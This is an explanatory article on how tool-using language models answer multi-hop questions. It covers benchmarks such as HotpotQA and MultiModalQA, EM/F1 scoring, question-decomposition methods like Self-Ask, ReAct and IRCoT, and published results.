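# Language models that use tools to answer multi-hop questions: how they work, how they are tested and where they fail

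## Multi-hop questions and the tools used to answer them

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on two or more facts, and often a reader must find one before looking for the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke before looking up his date of birth. Each step of finding or combining a fact is a hop, and a simpler question that covers one hop is a sub-question. Yang and colleagues call Thom Yorke, the link between the two hops, a bridge entity.

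Such questions are a common test for language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers connect them to search engines, table readers and other programs, and a multi-hop question tests whether a model can use those programs in a sensible order.

Researchers count hops in different ways. Yang and colleagues require information from more than one document, and *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) likewise counts the separate contexts a reader must visit, however many inferences they make there. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, count reasoning steps instead. Counting steps is better suited to studying tools because each step can become a request to a tool, wherever the evidence is.

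### Three common shapes

Trivedi and colleagues draw a question as a graph. Each node is a step, and an arrow runs from one step to any later step that relies on its answer. In a chain, each answer becomes part of the next sub-question. One of their examples is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The sub-question about currency can't name Northern Ireland until the earlier steps have identified it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the published dataset uses placeholders for these missing answers, so "#1" in a later sub-question stands for the answer to sub-question 1.

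In a comparison question, neither lookup depends on the other, and only the final comparison needs both results. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins. Haecker (June 1879 to April 1945) died at 65 and Watkins (September 1875 to May 1945) died at 69, so the answer is Watkins.

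The answer to an intersection question must meet several conditions at once. An example is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates had the nickname 'The Cobra'?" One method is to list all former Pirates and everyone nicknamed "The Cobra", then keep the names on both lists, which leaves the baseball player Dave Parker.

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their own questions by hand and found 42 chains, 27 comparisons and 15 questions answered by checking several properties at once. Of the other 16, eight required rarer kinds of reasoning, six needed only one paragraph, and two had no answer in the text.

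### One question traced in full

Real questions often nest one shape inside another. *MULTIMODALQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of the same name, with questions built from three operations, Compose (chaining), Compare and Intersect. The evidence is spread over text, tables and images. Each of these is a modality, and a question that needs facts from at least two of them is cross-modal.

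One example of a multi-hop question is which of the American actor Ben Piazza's films came earlier, the one in which Sylvester Stallone's son acted or the one with half a woman's face on its poster. The solver receives a table of Piazza's films, a set of images and a set of paragraphs. Some of the paragraphs and images are distractors, which do not help answer the question, such as a paragraph about a 1975 Italian comedy.

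| Sub-question | Modality that holds the answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which Piazza film did Sylvester Stallone's son act in? | Text: a paragraph about Sage Stallone | *Rocky V* |
| Which Piazza film has half a woman's face on its poster? | Image: the film posters | *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon* |
| What year does the list give for *Rocky V*? | Table: Piazza's filmography | 1990 |
| What year does the list give for *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*? | Table: Piazza's filmography | 1970 |
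| Which of the two years is earlier? | None: the solver compares the two table entries | 1970, so the answer is *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon* |

The paragraph about Sage Stallone also mentions his later, less prominent films, so the solver needs the table to tell which film the question means. The table lists *Rocky V*, in which Piazza played a doctor. The paragraph also gives the year 1990. For the other film in the comparison, the solver has to identify the title from a poster and then find its row in the table.

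### Why a model needs tools

A model that answers closed-book, with no tools or supplied documents, can use only what it retained from training. Some facts were never in the training data, such as the contents of a company's database or the look of a particular film poster. Others have changed since training. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, gives current prices and today's weather as examples. *Function calling*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, also presents tools as a way to reach data outside the training data.

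Models also get some facts wrong even though their training text covered them. Researchers call a fluent but false statement of this kind a hallucination. In *Multimodal Multi-hop Question Answering*, Rajabzadeh, Wang and colleagues (2023) list hallucination and false reasoning among the weaknesses that multi-hop questions exposed in the models of 2023. They suggest that poor access to relevant information may explain the bad results, but give no measurement to support this.

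Tools are not always worth using. Anthropic advises against them when a model can answer from training alone, as with general-knowledge questions, and notes that every call adds at least one round trip. The Piazza question is a borderline case, because a model may well give both release years without tools and still fail on the poster.

### Tool calls and the loop around them

A tool is a program outside the language model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a table reader or an image question-answerer. The model itself runs nothing. It writes a structured request, other software carries out the request, and the result comes back as new input. A tool call is one such request together with its reply. (OpenAI uses the phrase for the request alone and has a separate name for the reply, which leaves the number of calls the same.)

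The loop runs like this:

1. An application sends the model the question, along with a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. A program runs the tool with those inputs.
4. The reply enters the model's context, the material that the model receives as input for its next piece of text.
5. The model continues, either with another request, which returns the process to step 3, or with a final answer.

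In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather tool with Paris as the location, the tool returns 25 degrees Celsius, and the model writes a sentence containing that figure. A harder question may require the model to repeat this process many times. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's steps, its tool calls and the results.

The programmer's application may run the tool, or the company that hosts the model may run it on its servers, as Anthropic does for web search. Either way, the model receives the tool's description and reply, but not its code. So if an image tool misreads the title on a poster, the wrong title enters the context in the same form as the right one would. The context grows with each round because the application sends back the earlier requests and replies along with the original question.

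Rajabzadeh and colleagues apply the loop to multi-hop questions with four tools. Three handle text, tables and images, and the fourth is a web search for cases where the others return nothing useful. In one of the worked examples they wrote to prompt ChatGPT, the question is which of the football teams that visited the Dallas Cowboys' stadium for regular-season games in 2012 had no cheerleaders in 2017. The model first sends the text tool a sub-question about cheerleaders and gets back six teams, including the Chicago Bears and the Cleveland Browns. It then sends the same tool a sub-question about which teams played the Cowboys at that stadium and gets back the Bears, the Browns and Persepolis. The answer is the Bears and the Browns, the two teams on both lists.

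In this example, the sub-question about the stadium leaves out the 2012 season, and its answers include Persepolis, an Iranian soccer club. The intersection happens to remove Persepolis because it is not on the list of teams without cheerleaders, but it would have kept an American football team that lacked cheerleaders and played at the stadium in some other year.

The number of rounds a question takes also depends on whether one step needs the result of another. In the football example, neither list depends on the other, so a model could request both at once, and the interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI allow several requests in a single response. In a chain such as the one about Billy Giles, the model has to get the result "Belfast" before it can write the next request.

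### Scoring an answer: exact match and F1

Most experiments on multi-hop questions report exact match (EM) and F1, two scores also used in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Both are based on comparing the model's answer with a gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". EM is the share of answers that are otherwise identical to the gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, in any order.

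If the gold answer is "Chicago Bears" and the model replies "the Chicago Bears team", the clean-up removes "the" and leaves three words, two of which are in the gold answer.

- Precision, the share of the reply's words that are in the gold answer, is 2/3.
- Recall, the share of the gold answer's words that are in the reply, is 2/2 = 1.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.
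- EM is 0, because "Chicago Bears team" and "Chicago Bears" are not identical.

Researchers average both numbers over all questions and usually multiply by 100, so this reply counts as 80 in the F1 average and 0 in the EM average. When a question has several gold answers, they use the one that best matches the reply.

People also lose points under these rules. In *SQuAD*, human answers scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from optional extra words, as when one answer was "monsoon trough" and another was "movement of the monsoon trough". A system can therefore score somewhat below 100 and still answer as well as an attentive reader.

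Questions whose answer is a list need one more scoring rule. Talmor and colleagues take theirs from *DROP* (2019), a reading test that involves a lot of arithmetic. The scorer pairs each answer in the reply with the gold answer it overlaps most, computes F1 for each pair and averages the scores. If the gold list is "Chicago Bears" and "Cleveland Browns", a reply of "the Chicago Bears team" and "Cleveland Browns" gets (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9. *DROP* also gives no credit for an answer whose numbers don't match, so a reply of "15 yards" to a gold answer of "12 yards" scores 0, even though half of the words agree.

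### Four text-only test sets

Much of the evidence about multi-hop questions comes from text-only benchmarks. HotpotQA, by Yang and colleagues, has 112,779 questions that paid online workers wrote after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version, the system receives ten paragraphs, of which two are gold passages that contain the evidence and eight are distractors. In the other, it must search for the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The original 2018 system scored 59.0 F1 with the ten paragraphs and 34.4 when it had to search. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the difficulty of retrieving both gold passages.

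2WikiMultihopQA, by Ho and colleagues, contains 192,606 questions that a program generated from templates, using Wikipedia text and Wikidata, a database of linked facts. Some of its questions don't refer to the bridge entity. For example, answering a question about someone's paternal grandfather requires finding the person's father and then the father's father, but as *ConRAG* (2026) points out, the question doesn't mention the first of these men.

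MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues built it by joining existing single-hop questions and filtering out combinations that a model could answer while skipping a step. Bamboogle is a much smaller set of handwritten two-hop questions.

The older sets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 HotpotQA questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* tests models on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

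### From question to score

On any of these benchmarks, a model with tools has to split the question into sub-questions, choose a suitable tool (or none) for each, and read the results, which may be sentences, table cells or pictures. If the benchmark doesn't supply the documents, the model has to search for them. Developers often set a tool-call budget, the largest number of calls allowed for one question, so the model must choose its calls carefully. It also has to stop at the right moment, answering if the evidence is good enough and abstaining (refusing to answer) if it is not.

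## How MultiModalQA was built

MultiModalQA, the source of the Ben Piazza question, contains 29,918 questions, of which 35.7% are cross-modal. Researchers still use it to test new methods, as Mezzi, Massacci and colleagues did in *EDMA* (2026) with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program created the cross-modal questions by joining simpler ones, and paid workers reworded the results. Many of the dataset's strengths and weaknesses come from this method.

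### From a Wikipedia table to simple questions

Talmor and colleagues started with a copy of English Wikipedia from January 1, 2020, which held about three million tables. They kept the approximately 700,000 tables that had 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated images. They connected each table to pictures and paragraphs about the same things, usually through Wikipedia's own links. For example, the titles in a table of an actor's films often link to articles about the films. They call a linked item like this a WikiEntity.

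Talmor and colleagues collected 56,824 images from the linked articles and only 889 from inside table cells. A film's article usually has a poster, so the links in a table of films lead to a set of posters. The researchers left out images that don't identify anything in particular, such as a logo used for several different films.

MultiModalQA takes its text questions from three older datasets, along with the one or two gold paragraphs that answer each question. It uses 6,644 questions from Natural Questions (a collection of real Google searches), 1,246 from BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions) and 4,733 from HotpotQA. It attaches a question to a table if the same entity appears in both.

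A program generated the table questions from a template. Each question named a table, gave a value from one column, and asked for the cells that go with it in another column. The program could also generate questions about the largest or smallest value, or the most recent date.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the image questions. Some questions are about a single picture, such as what color Roger Federer's hair is. Others are about all the pictures in a table column, such as which of several statues features a horse. Talmor and colleagues told the workers to ask only about features that would be the same in another picture of the same thing, such as what the Statue of Liberty holds in her right hand, and not the color of the sky behind her. The number of image questions is unclear, because the main text of the paper gives 2,764 about single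 pictures and 7,773 about lists of pictures, while the appendix gives 2,268 and 2,223.

### Building one question by hand

A program then joins these simple questions with Compose, Intersect or Compare:

- **Compose** takes a question that names an entity and replaces the name with a second question whose answer is that entity.
- **Intersect** takes two questions that each have several answers and keeps the answers they share.
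- **Compare** takes two questions with one answer each, finds both answers in the table, and compares their values in a column of numbers or dates.

Li, Li and Nie (2022), in *MMCoQA*, print a MultiModalQA question about the Buffalo Sabres, an ice hockey team, together with its intermediate answer. That is enough to rebuild it with Compose, in slightly simplified wording:

1. Start with a question about the table of free agents (players free to sign with a new team) in the Sabres' 2019–20 season: "What team was John Gilmour on?" The answer is the New York Rangers.
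2. Find an image question whose answer is John Gilmour: "Which player is not wearing a helmet?"
3. Replace the name in the table question with the image question: "What team was the player not wearing a helmet on?" The answer is still the New York Rangers.
4. Add the titles of the table and the page, so that the question makes sense to someone who can't see the table.
5. Give the result to a worker, who turns it into more natural English.

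A solver has to work in the opposite order, starting with the photographs and then looking up Gilmour in the table. Talmor and colleagues write this question type as Compose(TableQ, ImageListQ), with the last hop first.

The helmet is not a very stable feature, since Gilmour may well wear one in other photographs. The question has a clear answer for a solver given the right picture, but one who searches the web could find a different picture and answer differently.

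### Rewording and distractors

The rewording involved 971 workers and cost an average of 33 cents per question. One worker rewrote each question, and one to three others checked that it still meant the same thing. Workers earned a bonus if their wording differed enough from the machine's, and another if a test model answered their first version correctly but a revised version incorrectly. The second bonus probably made the questions harder for the models of 2021 than ordinary rewording would have.

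Talmor and colleagues then added distractors. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which one or two are gold. A retrieval program chose the others from Wikipedia because they resembled the question. A distractor can't come from the same article as a gold paragraph or contain the exact gold answer. A question about a single image also comes with up to 15 distractor images, taken from entities in the same table. Questions about a list of images need no extra ones, because the solver already has to choose among the images in the list.

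### What the questions look like

Every question follows one of 16 templates, each a fixed combination of modalities and operations. Four templates use a single modality and 12 are cross-modal.

| Type of question | Templates | Share of questions | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | 31.0% | What was the capital of the territory that opposed Ohio in the Toledo War? Detroit |
| Table only | 1 | 18.3% | Does Baden-Württemberg or Thuringia have more residents? Baden-Württemberg |
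| Images only | 2 | 15.0% | What weapon is the statue in Nottingham holding? A bow |
| Compose | 6 | 24.3% | At what age did the Cleveland Cavaliers player with 6,190 rebounds enter the NBA? 19 |
| Compare | 3 | 6.4% | Did Buick or the brand whose logo is a cross win the First Data 500 less often? Buick |
| Intersect | 3 | 5.1% | Which common law state has an eagle on its flag and a college in the North region of a certain sports league? Iowa |

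Some single-modality questions also take more than one step. To answer the one about the Toledo War, a reader has to find out which territory opposed Ohio and then look up its capital. This is why about 60% of the questions are compositional, although only 35.7% are cross-modal.

Long chains across modalities are rare. The Piazza question needs text, a table and an image, and the only template that combines all three accounts for 0.8% of the dataset. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *FCMR*, count 205 such questions and argue that this is too few to test complex reasoning thoroughly. A model's average score over the whole dataset is therefore very weak evidence of how well it answers questions like the Piazza one.

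Kim, Bang and colleagues (2025) report in *OMHBench* that the questions also go from an image to text about twice as often as from text to an image. When they reversed some questions in MultiModalQA and a similar dataset, MuMuQA, to make the two orders equally common, the accuracy of the models they tested fell by up to 18%. A good score on the original questions may therefore depend partly on the more common order.

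Film accounts for 36% of the questions and television for 19%, so more than half of the dataset is about entertainment. Many image questions are about posters, which are quite different from medical scans or engineering drawings. The questions average 18.2 words and the answers 2.1 words. Only 7.4% of the questions have a list as their final answer, but lists make up 18.9% of the intermediate answers, so a solver often has to carry several candidates from one hop to the next.

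The dataset has 23,817 questions for training, 2,441 for development (checking a system while building it) and 3,660 for the final test. Talmor and colleagues deliberately made cross-modal questions a larger share of the development and test sets (40.1%) than of the training set (34.6%). They also kept the tables, images and paragraphs of the development and test sets separate.

### The two original systems

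Talmor and colleagues built two systems, AutoRouting and ImplicitDecomp, out of similar parts. Both have a module for each modality:

- The text module selects a run of words from one of the paragraphs, or answers yes or no.
- The table module selects cells and can add, average or count them.
- The image module chooses from a fixed list of answers that occur in the training questions, or selects the images that fit a description.

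Both systems also have a classifier that reads the question and predicts its template, which it gets right about 91% of the time.

AutoRouting uses the predicted template only to guess which modality holds the final answer. It then sends the whole question to the module for that modality and returns the module's answer. For the Sabres question, the final answer is in the table, so the table module receives the question and the list of free agents but not the photographs, and it has to guess which player is not wearing a helmet.

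ImplicitDecomp treats the template as a short program. For the Sabres question, it would run the following two hops:

1. The image module receives the whole question, the template, the hop number and the photographs. If it works correctly, it returns "John Gilmour".
2. The table module receives the question, the template, the new hop number, the table and the name "John Gilmour". If it works correctly, it returns "New York Rangers".

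Each module learns during training which part of the question matters at each hop, so the system never writes a sub-question such as "Which player is not wearing a helmet?" Talmor and colleagues therefore call the decomposition implicit. This training was possible because the construction method records each question's template and intermediate answers, which are not available for questions from real users.

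The results on the test set were as follows:

| Questions | AutoRouting (EM / F1) | ImplicitDecomp (EM / F1) | People (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-modality | 48.9 / 57.1 | 51.1 / 58.8 | 87.9 / 92.5 |
| Cross-modal | 32.0 / 38.2 | 46.5 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 90.1 |
| All | 42.1 / 49.5 | 49.3 / 55.9 | 86.2 / 91.2 |

ImplicitDecomp gains 13.5 F1 points on cross-modal questions but only 1.7 on single-modality questions. The second hop probably explains the difference, because both systems use just one module for a single-modality question. Each system's score comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. ImplicitDecomp still can't use all three modalities for the Piazza question, because it has two hops and each uses only one modality.

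### How well people do

Nine expert annotators answered 145 questions, using a screen that let them switch between the table, the images and the ten paragraphs. Their score of 91.2 F1 is 35 points above ImplicitDecomp's. When people had to find the evidence in all of Wikipedia, they scored 84.8 F1, about six points lower than with the supplied context.

Talmor and colleagues also read the human answers and judged 94.5% to be identical or equivalent to the gold answer. Another 4.8% were human mistakes, which they attribute to fatigue from reading so much material, and 0.7% involved an error in the question. Out of 145 questions, that is 137 correct answers, seven mistakes and one faulty question. Scores from a sample this small are uncertain by several points, so a system that scores 92 F1 has not clearly outperformed people.

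### What the design tests and what it leaves out

MultiModalQA mainly tests whether a system can find the relevant part of the supplied material and carry an answer from one modality to another. Talmor and colleagues checked 50 of the compositional questions by hand and found that 46 required more than one hop. Of the other four, three had distractors too weak to matter, as when a question asks for a year and the context contains only one. The fourth had a redundant clue, such as a description of one of Donald Trump's TV shows when the context includes only one of them.

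Talmor and colleagues acknowledge that the questions don't reflect what people usually ask, but argue that templates are cheap and give them control over the mix of questions. Chang, Narang and colleagues (2022), in *WebQA*, object that once a system has detected the template, it only has to fill in the blanks. They suspect that this approach would fail on real users' questions, where the template is less obvious. The 2021 results partly support them, since the classifier nearly always found the right template. But ImplicitDecomp scored only 55.9 F1, so filling in the blanks was hard for the models of the time.

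In the standard setting, the solver also doesn't have to search, because the evidence is always among the one table, ten paragraphs and limited set of images it receives. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, criticize earlier benchmarks for short chains and small sets of candidates. Their benchmark has 1,863 questions, and a system must find the evidence among 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images. They report an average of 3.50 hops, but they count identifying what a picture shows as a hop. In MultiModalQA, recognizing Gilmour in a photograph is part of answering a single image question, so the two hop counts aren't directly comparable.

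MultiModalQA can also be used without the supplied context, as in the human test over all of Wikipedia. The program adds table and page titles to each question to make this possible. The titles also make the search easier, because a question about the free agents of a particular Sabres season nearly identifies the table.

EM and F1 depend only on the final answer, so a system that calls the image module once gets the same score as one that calls it 20 times for the same answer. The number of calls could vary little in the original systems, since AutoRouting always uses one module and ImplicitDecomp runs at most two hops. A language model that chooses its own calls may make many more, so anyone comparing tool use has to record the calls separately.

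### Related datasets

HybridQA, by Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020), covers tables and text but not images. Workers wrote each of its 69,611 questions while looking at one of 13,000 Wikipedia tables and the passages linked from it. Most questions need two or three hops, and the most common pattern goes from a passage to the table to another passage. The best original system scored 43.8 EM, against 88.2 for people. Systems that used only the tables or only the passages scored below 20.

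ManyModalQA, also from 2020, has about 10,000 questions over text, tables and images. Each question needs only one modality, so the main difficulty is choosing the right one. Chang and colleagues point out that every answer is a single word.

MMCoQA turns MultiModalQA into conversations. Li and colleagues had four computer science students split the complex questions and arrange the pieces into 1,179 dialogues with 5,753 questions. The Sabres question became two turns, one asking which player had no helmet and the other asking what team "he" was on. A system has to find its evidence among 218,285 passages, 10,042 tables and 57,058 images. The original system scored 2.2 F1 on the test set. When Li and colleagues added the right evidence to its search results by hand, it scored 28.3.

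## Breaking a question into sub-questions

A language model that uses an ordinary search engine has to write a separate request for each hop. It can write all the requests before the first tool call, or write each one after reading the reply to the previous one. ImplicitDecomp, in contrast, never writes a sub-question.

Splitting also helps a model that has no tools. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 family often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer both hops separately. They called this the compositionality gap. For questions about the birth year of a book's author, the gap is the share of books for which a model gives the right author for the book and the right birth year for the author, but the wrong year when it receives only the book. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including some from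 the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

### A full plan written first

In *least-to-most prompting*, the model writes the whole list of sub-questions at the start. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that takes a question and two sets of worked examples, one for splitting the question and one for solving the sub-questions. It returns the answer to the last question on the list.

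1. The model reads the splitting examples and the question, and writes a list of simpler questions.
2. A program adds the original question to the end of the list.
3. The model reads the solving examples and answers the first question on the list.
4. The program adds that question and its answer to the prompt, followed by the next question, and the model answers again.
5. Step 4 repeats until the model has answered the original question.

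For example, a model might be asked how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has five and Anna has two more than Elsa. It first works out how many Anna has (seven), then adds Elsa's five to get 12.

Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting with GPT-3 on puzzles and arithmetic, without any tools. In one puzzle, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so "think, machine" gives "ke". On lists of 12 words, least-to-most prompting was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning but no separate sub-questions.

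On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the overall gain was much smaller, from 60.9% to 62.4%. Most of it came from problems with five or more steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. On two-step problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.7% to 74.5%. The model could solve almost all of the problems it still got wrong when a person wrote the sub-questions for it, so the difficult part was finding the right sub-questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that examples of splitting one kind of problem usually don't help with another kind.

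### When a plan made in advance fails

Search adds a difficulty that these tests didn't have, because what to search for next can depend on what earlier searches found. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article doesn't mention the country. A reader has to find out that a company called Mack Rides built it and then search for that company, so a plan written before the first search can't include the company's name.

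The plan could instead contain the sub-question "Where is that company based?" This works in least-to-most prompting because the model has the earlier answer in its prompt. But a search engine that receives only the sub-question cannot identify the company.

Putting both hops into one query can also fail. *SD-Search* (2026) compares how several search agents tried to find out when Alexander of Masovia's father died. One agent, AutoRefine, put the son's name, the word "father" and the date of death into a single query. The search engine returned a document about Alexander, and the agent extracted Alexander's own dates. The SD-Search agent searched for the father first, found Siemowit IV, and then searched for his date of death.

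A plan can avoid the problem with placeholders such as MuSiQue's "#1", which a program fills in as the answers arrive. In *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026), the model writes its plan as a Python program whose variables hold the earlier answers. For "How old was Virginia Bruce when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*?", the program looks up the film's year and her birth year, and Python does the arithmetic. A developer can also read the program to check whether a mistake came from the plan. The method still has trouble with unexpected replies. In one failure, a search found nothing, and the program treated its own "not found" marker as an answer.

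Placeholders fix the wording of a sub-question, but the plan can still have the wrong steps. A search may return several names, or a question may depend on a person it never mentions, as in 2WikiMultihopQA's questions about paternal grandfathers.

Comparison questions are much easier to plan. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) uses one model call to detect them, so the system can write all their sub-questions at the start, which also saves time. For other questions, the system puts the entity found in the previous hop into the next sub-question.

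### One follow-up question at a time

In Self-Ask, a method from Press and colleagues, the model writes each sub-question only when it is needed. The model receives a question, some worked examples and access to Google Search, and returns a short answer.

1. The model reads the question and writes one follow-up question.
2. The search engine returns an answer to it.
3. The model reads the original question along with all the follow-up questions and answers so far.
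4. It writes another follow-up question, which returns the process to step 2, or gives the final answer.

For the question about Billy Giles, the model would ask which country Belfast is in only after a search had returned "Belfast". Each sub-question therefore contains a real name, so the search engine can handle it. But every hop has to wait for the one before, even in a comparison where the order doesn't matter.

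Some questions don't need splitting because a single document contains the whole answer. *Hi-Q* (2026) therefore searches with the full question first. If the results don't answer it, the model splits the question in two and starts with the part that the other depends on. It splits each part again only if the evidence for that part is too weak.

### Reasoning between tool calls

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write notes to itself between tool requests. The model receives a question, a few worked examples and a set of permitted actions, and produces an answer with a readable record of how it got there.

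1. The model writes a thought, such as a plan, a fact taken from the last reply or an idea for a better search.
2. It writes an action.
3. A program carries out the action and returns an observation.
4. The cycle repeats until the model chooses the action that gives a final answer, or reaches a limit on steps.

At each step, the model chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions and L is the set of all possible texts. A text from L, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world. It only changes the context from c to (c, thought) for the next step. A thought may contain a sub-question, but the method doesn't require one.

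For HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues let the model search for a Wikipedia article and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct scored 27.4 EM, compared with 25.7 for the same actions without thoughts. Closed-book chain-of-thought prompting scored 29.4. The best combination, which scored 35.1, used ReAct first and, if there was no answer after seven steps, took the most common answer from 21 closed-book attempts.

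Yao and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the closed-book failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of the closed-book ones, and a common error was getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. The search tool was deliberately weak, so ReAct would probably do better with a modern search engine.

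It's also unclear how much the thoughts themselves help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reexamines ReAct on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. It attributes ReAct's good results to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. AlfWorld doesn't involve looking up facts, so this finding may not apply to multi-hop questions.

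IRCoT, a system by Khot and colleagues, uses its reasoning as the search query. It takes a question and a collection of documents and returns up to 15 paragraphs.

1. A program searches with the original question.
2. The model reads the paragraphs found so far and writes the next sentence of its reasoning. If it writes more, the program keeps only the first sentence.
3. The program searches with that sentence and adds the results to the set.
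4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains the words "answer is", or until the model has written eight sentences.
5. The model reads the whole set and answers the question from the beginning.

For Lost Gravity, the next query would be a sentence stating that Mack Rides built the ride, so the search would include the manufacturer's name without an explicit sub-question.

Khot and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search, using the same search engine for both. With GPT-3 and 500 test questions per dataset, IRCoT raised F1 by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. On IIRC, a fourth dataset, it found many more of the paragraphs labelled as necessary for the answer, but its answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 had already learned the relevant facts in training. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also did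 better with IRCoT than GPT-3 did with a single search, although GPT-3 is 58 times larger.

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended ReAct to images. ChatGPT then accepted only text, so a program gave it the file path of each image. When ChatGPT needed to know what was in an image, it wrote the watchword "Assistant," followed by a request and the path. The program detected the watchword, ran a suitable image tool and returned the result as text. An object detector, for example, returned the name of each object with four numbers for its position. Yang, Li and colleagues show many examples but give no accuracy figures, because they found no suitable benchmark with labeled answers.

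### A planning graph that grows with the evidence

All of these methods follow a single path, so a wrong reply can cause errors in every later step. *MMAPG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph instead. It takes a question, a collection of texts and images, and a maximum number of steps, and returns an answer.

1. A program creates a graph that contains only the question.
2. The model reads a rough overall plan and a description of the graph so far.
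3. It chooses what to add next (a sub-question, a search, an answer or a stop signal) and which existing nodes the addition builds on.
4. The program carries out the choice and adds the result to the graph, even if the result is that a search found nothing.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model chooses to stop or reaches the limit.

The model can build on any earlier node, so it can abandon a bad path without starting again. For example, one question is about a character that the performer Parignya Pandya Shah played in an animated series, and the only clue to the series is a pair of yellow gloves on its poster. A search for the gloves brings up the wrong shows. The model can then go back to the performer's name, find the series she worked on, and check only their posters.

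Hu and colleagues tested the system on MultiModalQA using general-purpose models, including Llama 3 70B, without further training. Without the graph, F1 fell from 70.4 to 58.6 on multi-hop questions but only from 75.3 to 72.4 on single-hop questions, as one would expect if the graph mainly helps with long chains. But they acknowledge that the graph leads to extra steps and more model calls, and some of the gain may come from this extra work.

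### The 2023 study by Rajabzadeh and colleagues

Rajabzadeh and colleagues combined follow-up questions with tools for several modalities. In their method, each sub-question must involve one hop and one modality, and the model must name the tool that should answer it. They argue that ReAct and mm-ReAct don't necessarily produce such simple sub-questions, so they may make more calls than necessary.

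As in the earlier example about football teams, a program runs the tool the model names and returns the reply. The process ends when the model gives a final answer or has made 12 calls.

The text tool was Instructor-large, a retrieval model that matches a question to passages with a similar meaning. TAPAS answered questions about tables, BLIP-2 answered questions about images, and the web search used Google. Rajabzadeh and colleagues used these tools without training them further.

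They tested ChatGPT and four smaller models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. To teach the smaller models the method, they wrote eight worked examples and had ChatGPT produce similar dialogues for 2,000 training questions from each benchmark. They then fine-tuned the smaller models (trained them further) with a single pass through these dialogues. They used QLoRA, a memory-saving technique that trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

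The study compared this method with two others. One was mm-ReAct, for which they fine-tuned the smaller models on dialogues in the mm-ReAct style. In the other, called ToolsAnswer, each of the four tools receives the whole question once, and the model answers from their replies. The smaller models had no fine-tuning for ToolsAnswer. On the development questions of MultiModalQA, the results were as follows:

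| Model | ToolsAnswer (EM / F1 / calls) | mm-ReAct (EM / F1 / calls) | One sub-question at a time (EM / F1 / calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 7B | 0.0 / 9.36 / 4 | 1.32 / 14.50 / 11.52 | 18.50 / 25.12 / 9.69 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 / 15.24 / 4 | 6.51 / 23.18 / 10.60 | 21.32 / 31.14 / 8.14 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.21 / 17.32 / 4 | 9.87 / 27.45 / 10.53 | 23.14 / 35.21 / 8.75 |
| Falcon 40B | 14.12 / 33.92 / 4 | 18.94 / 45.34 / 8.24 | 41.18 / 56.74 / 6.34 |
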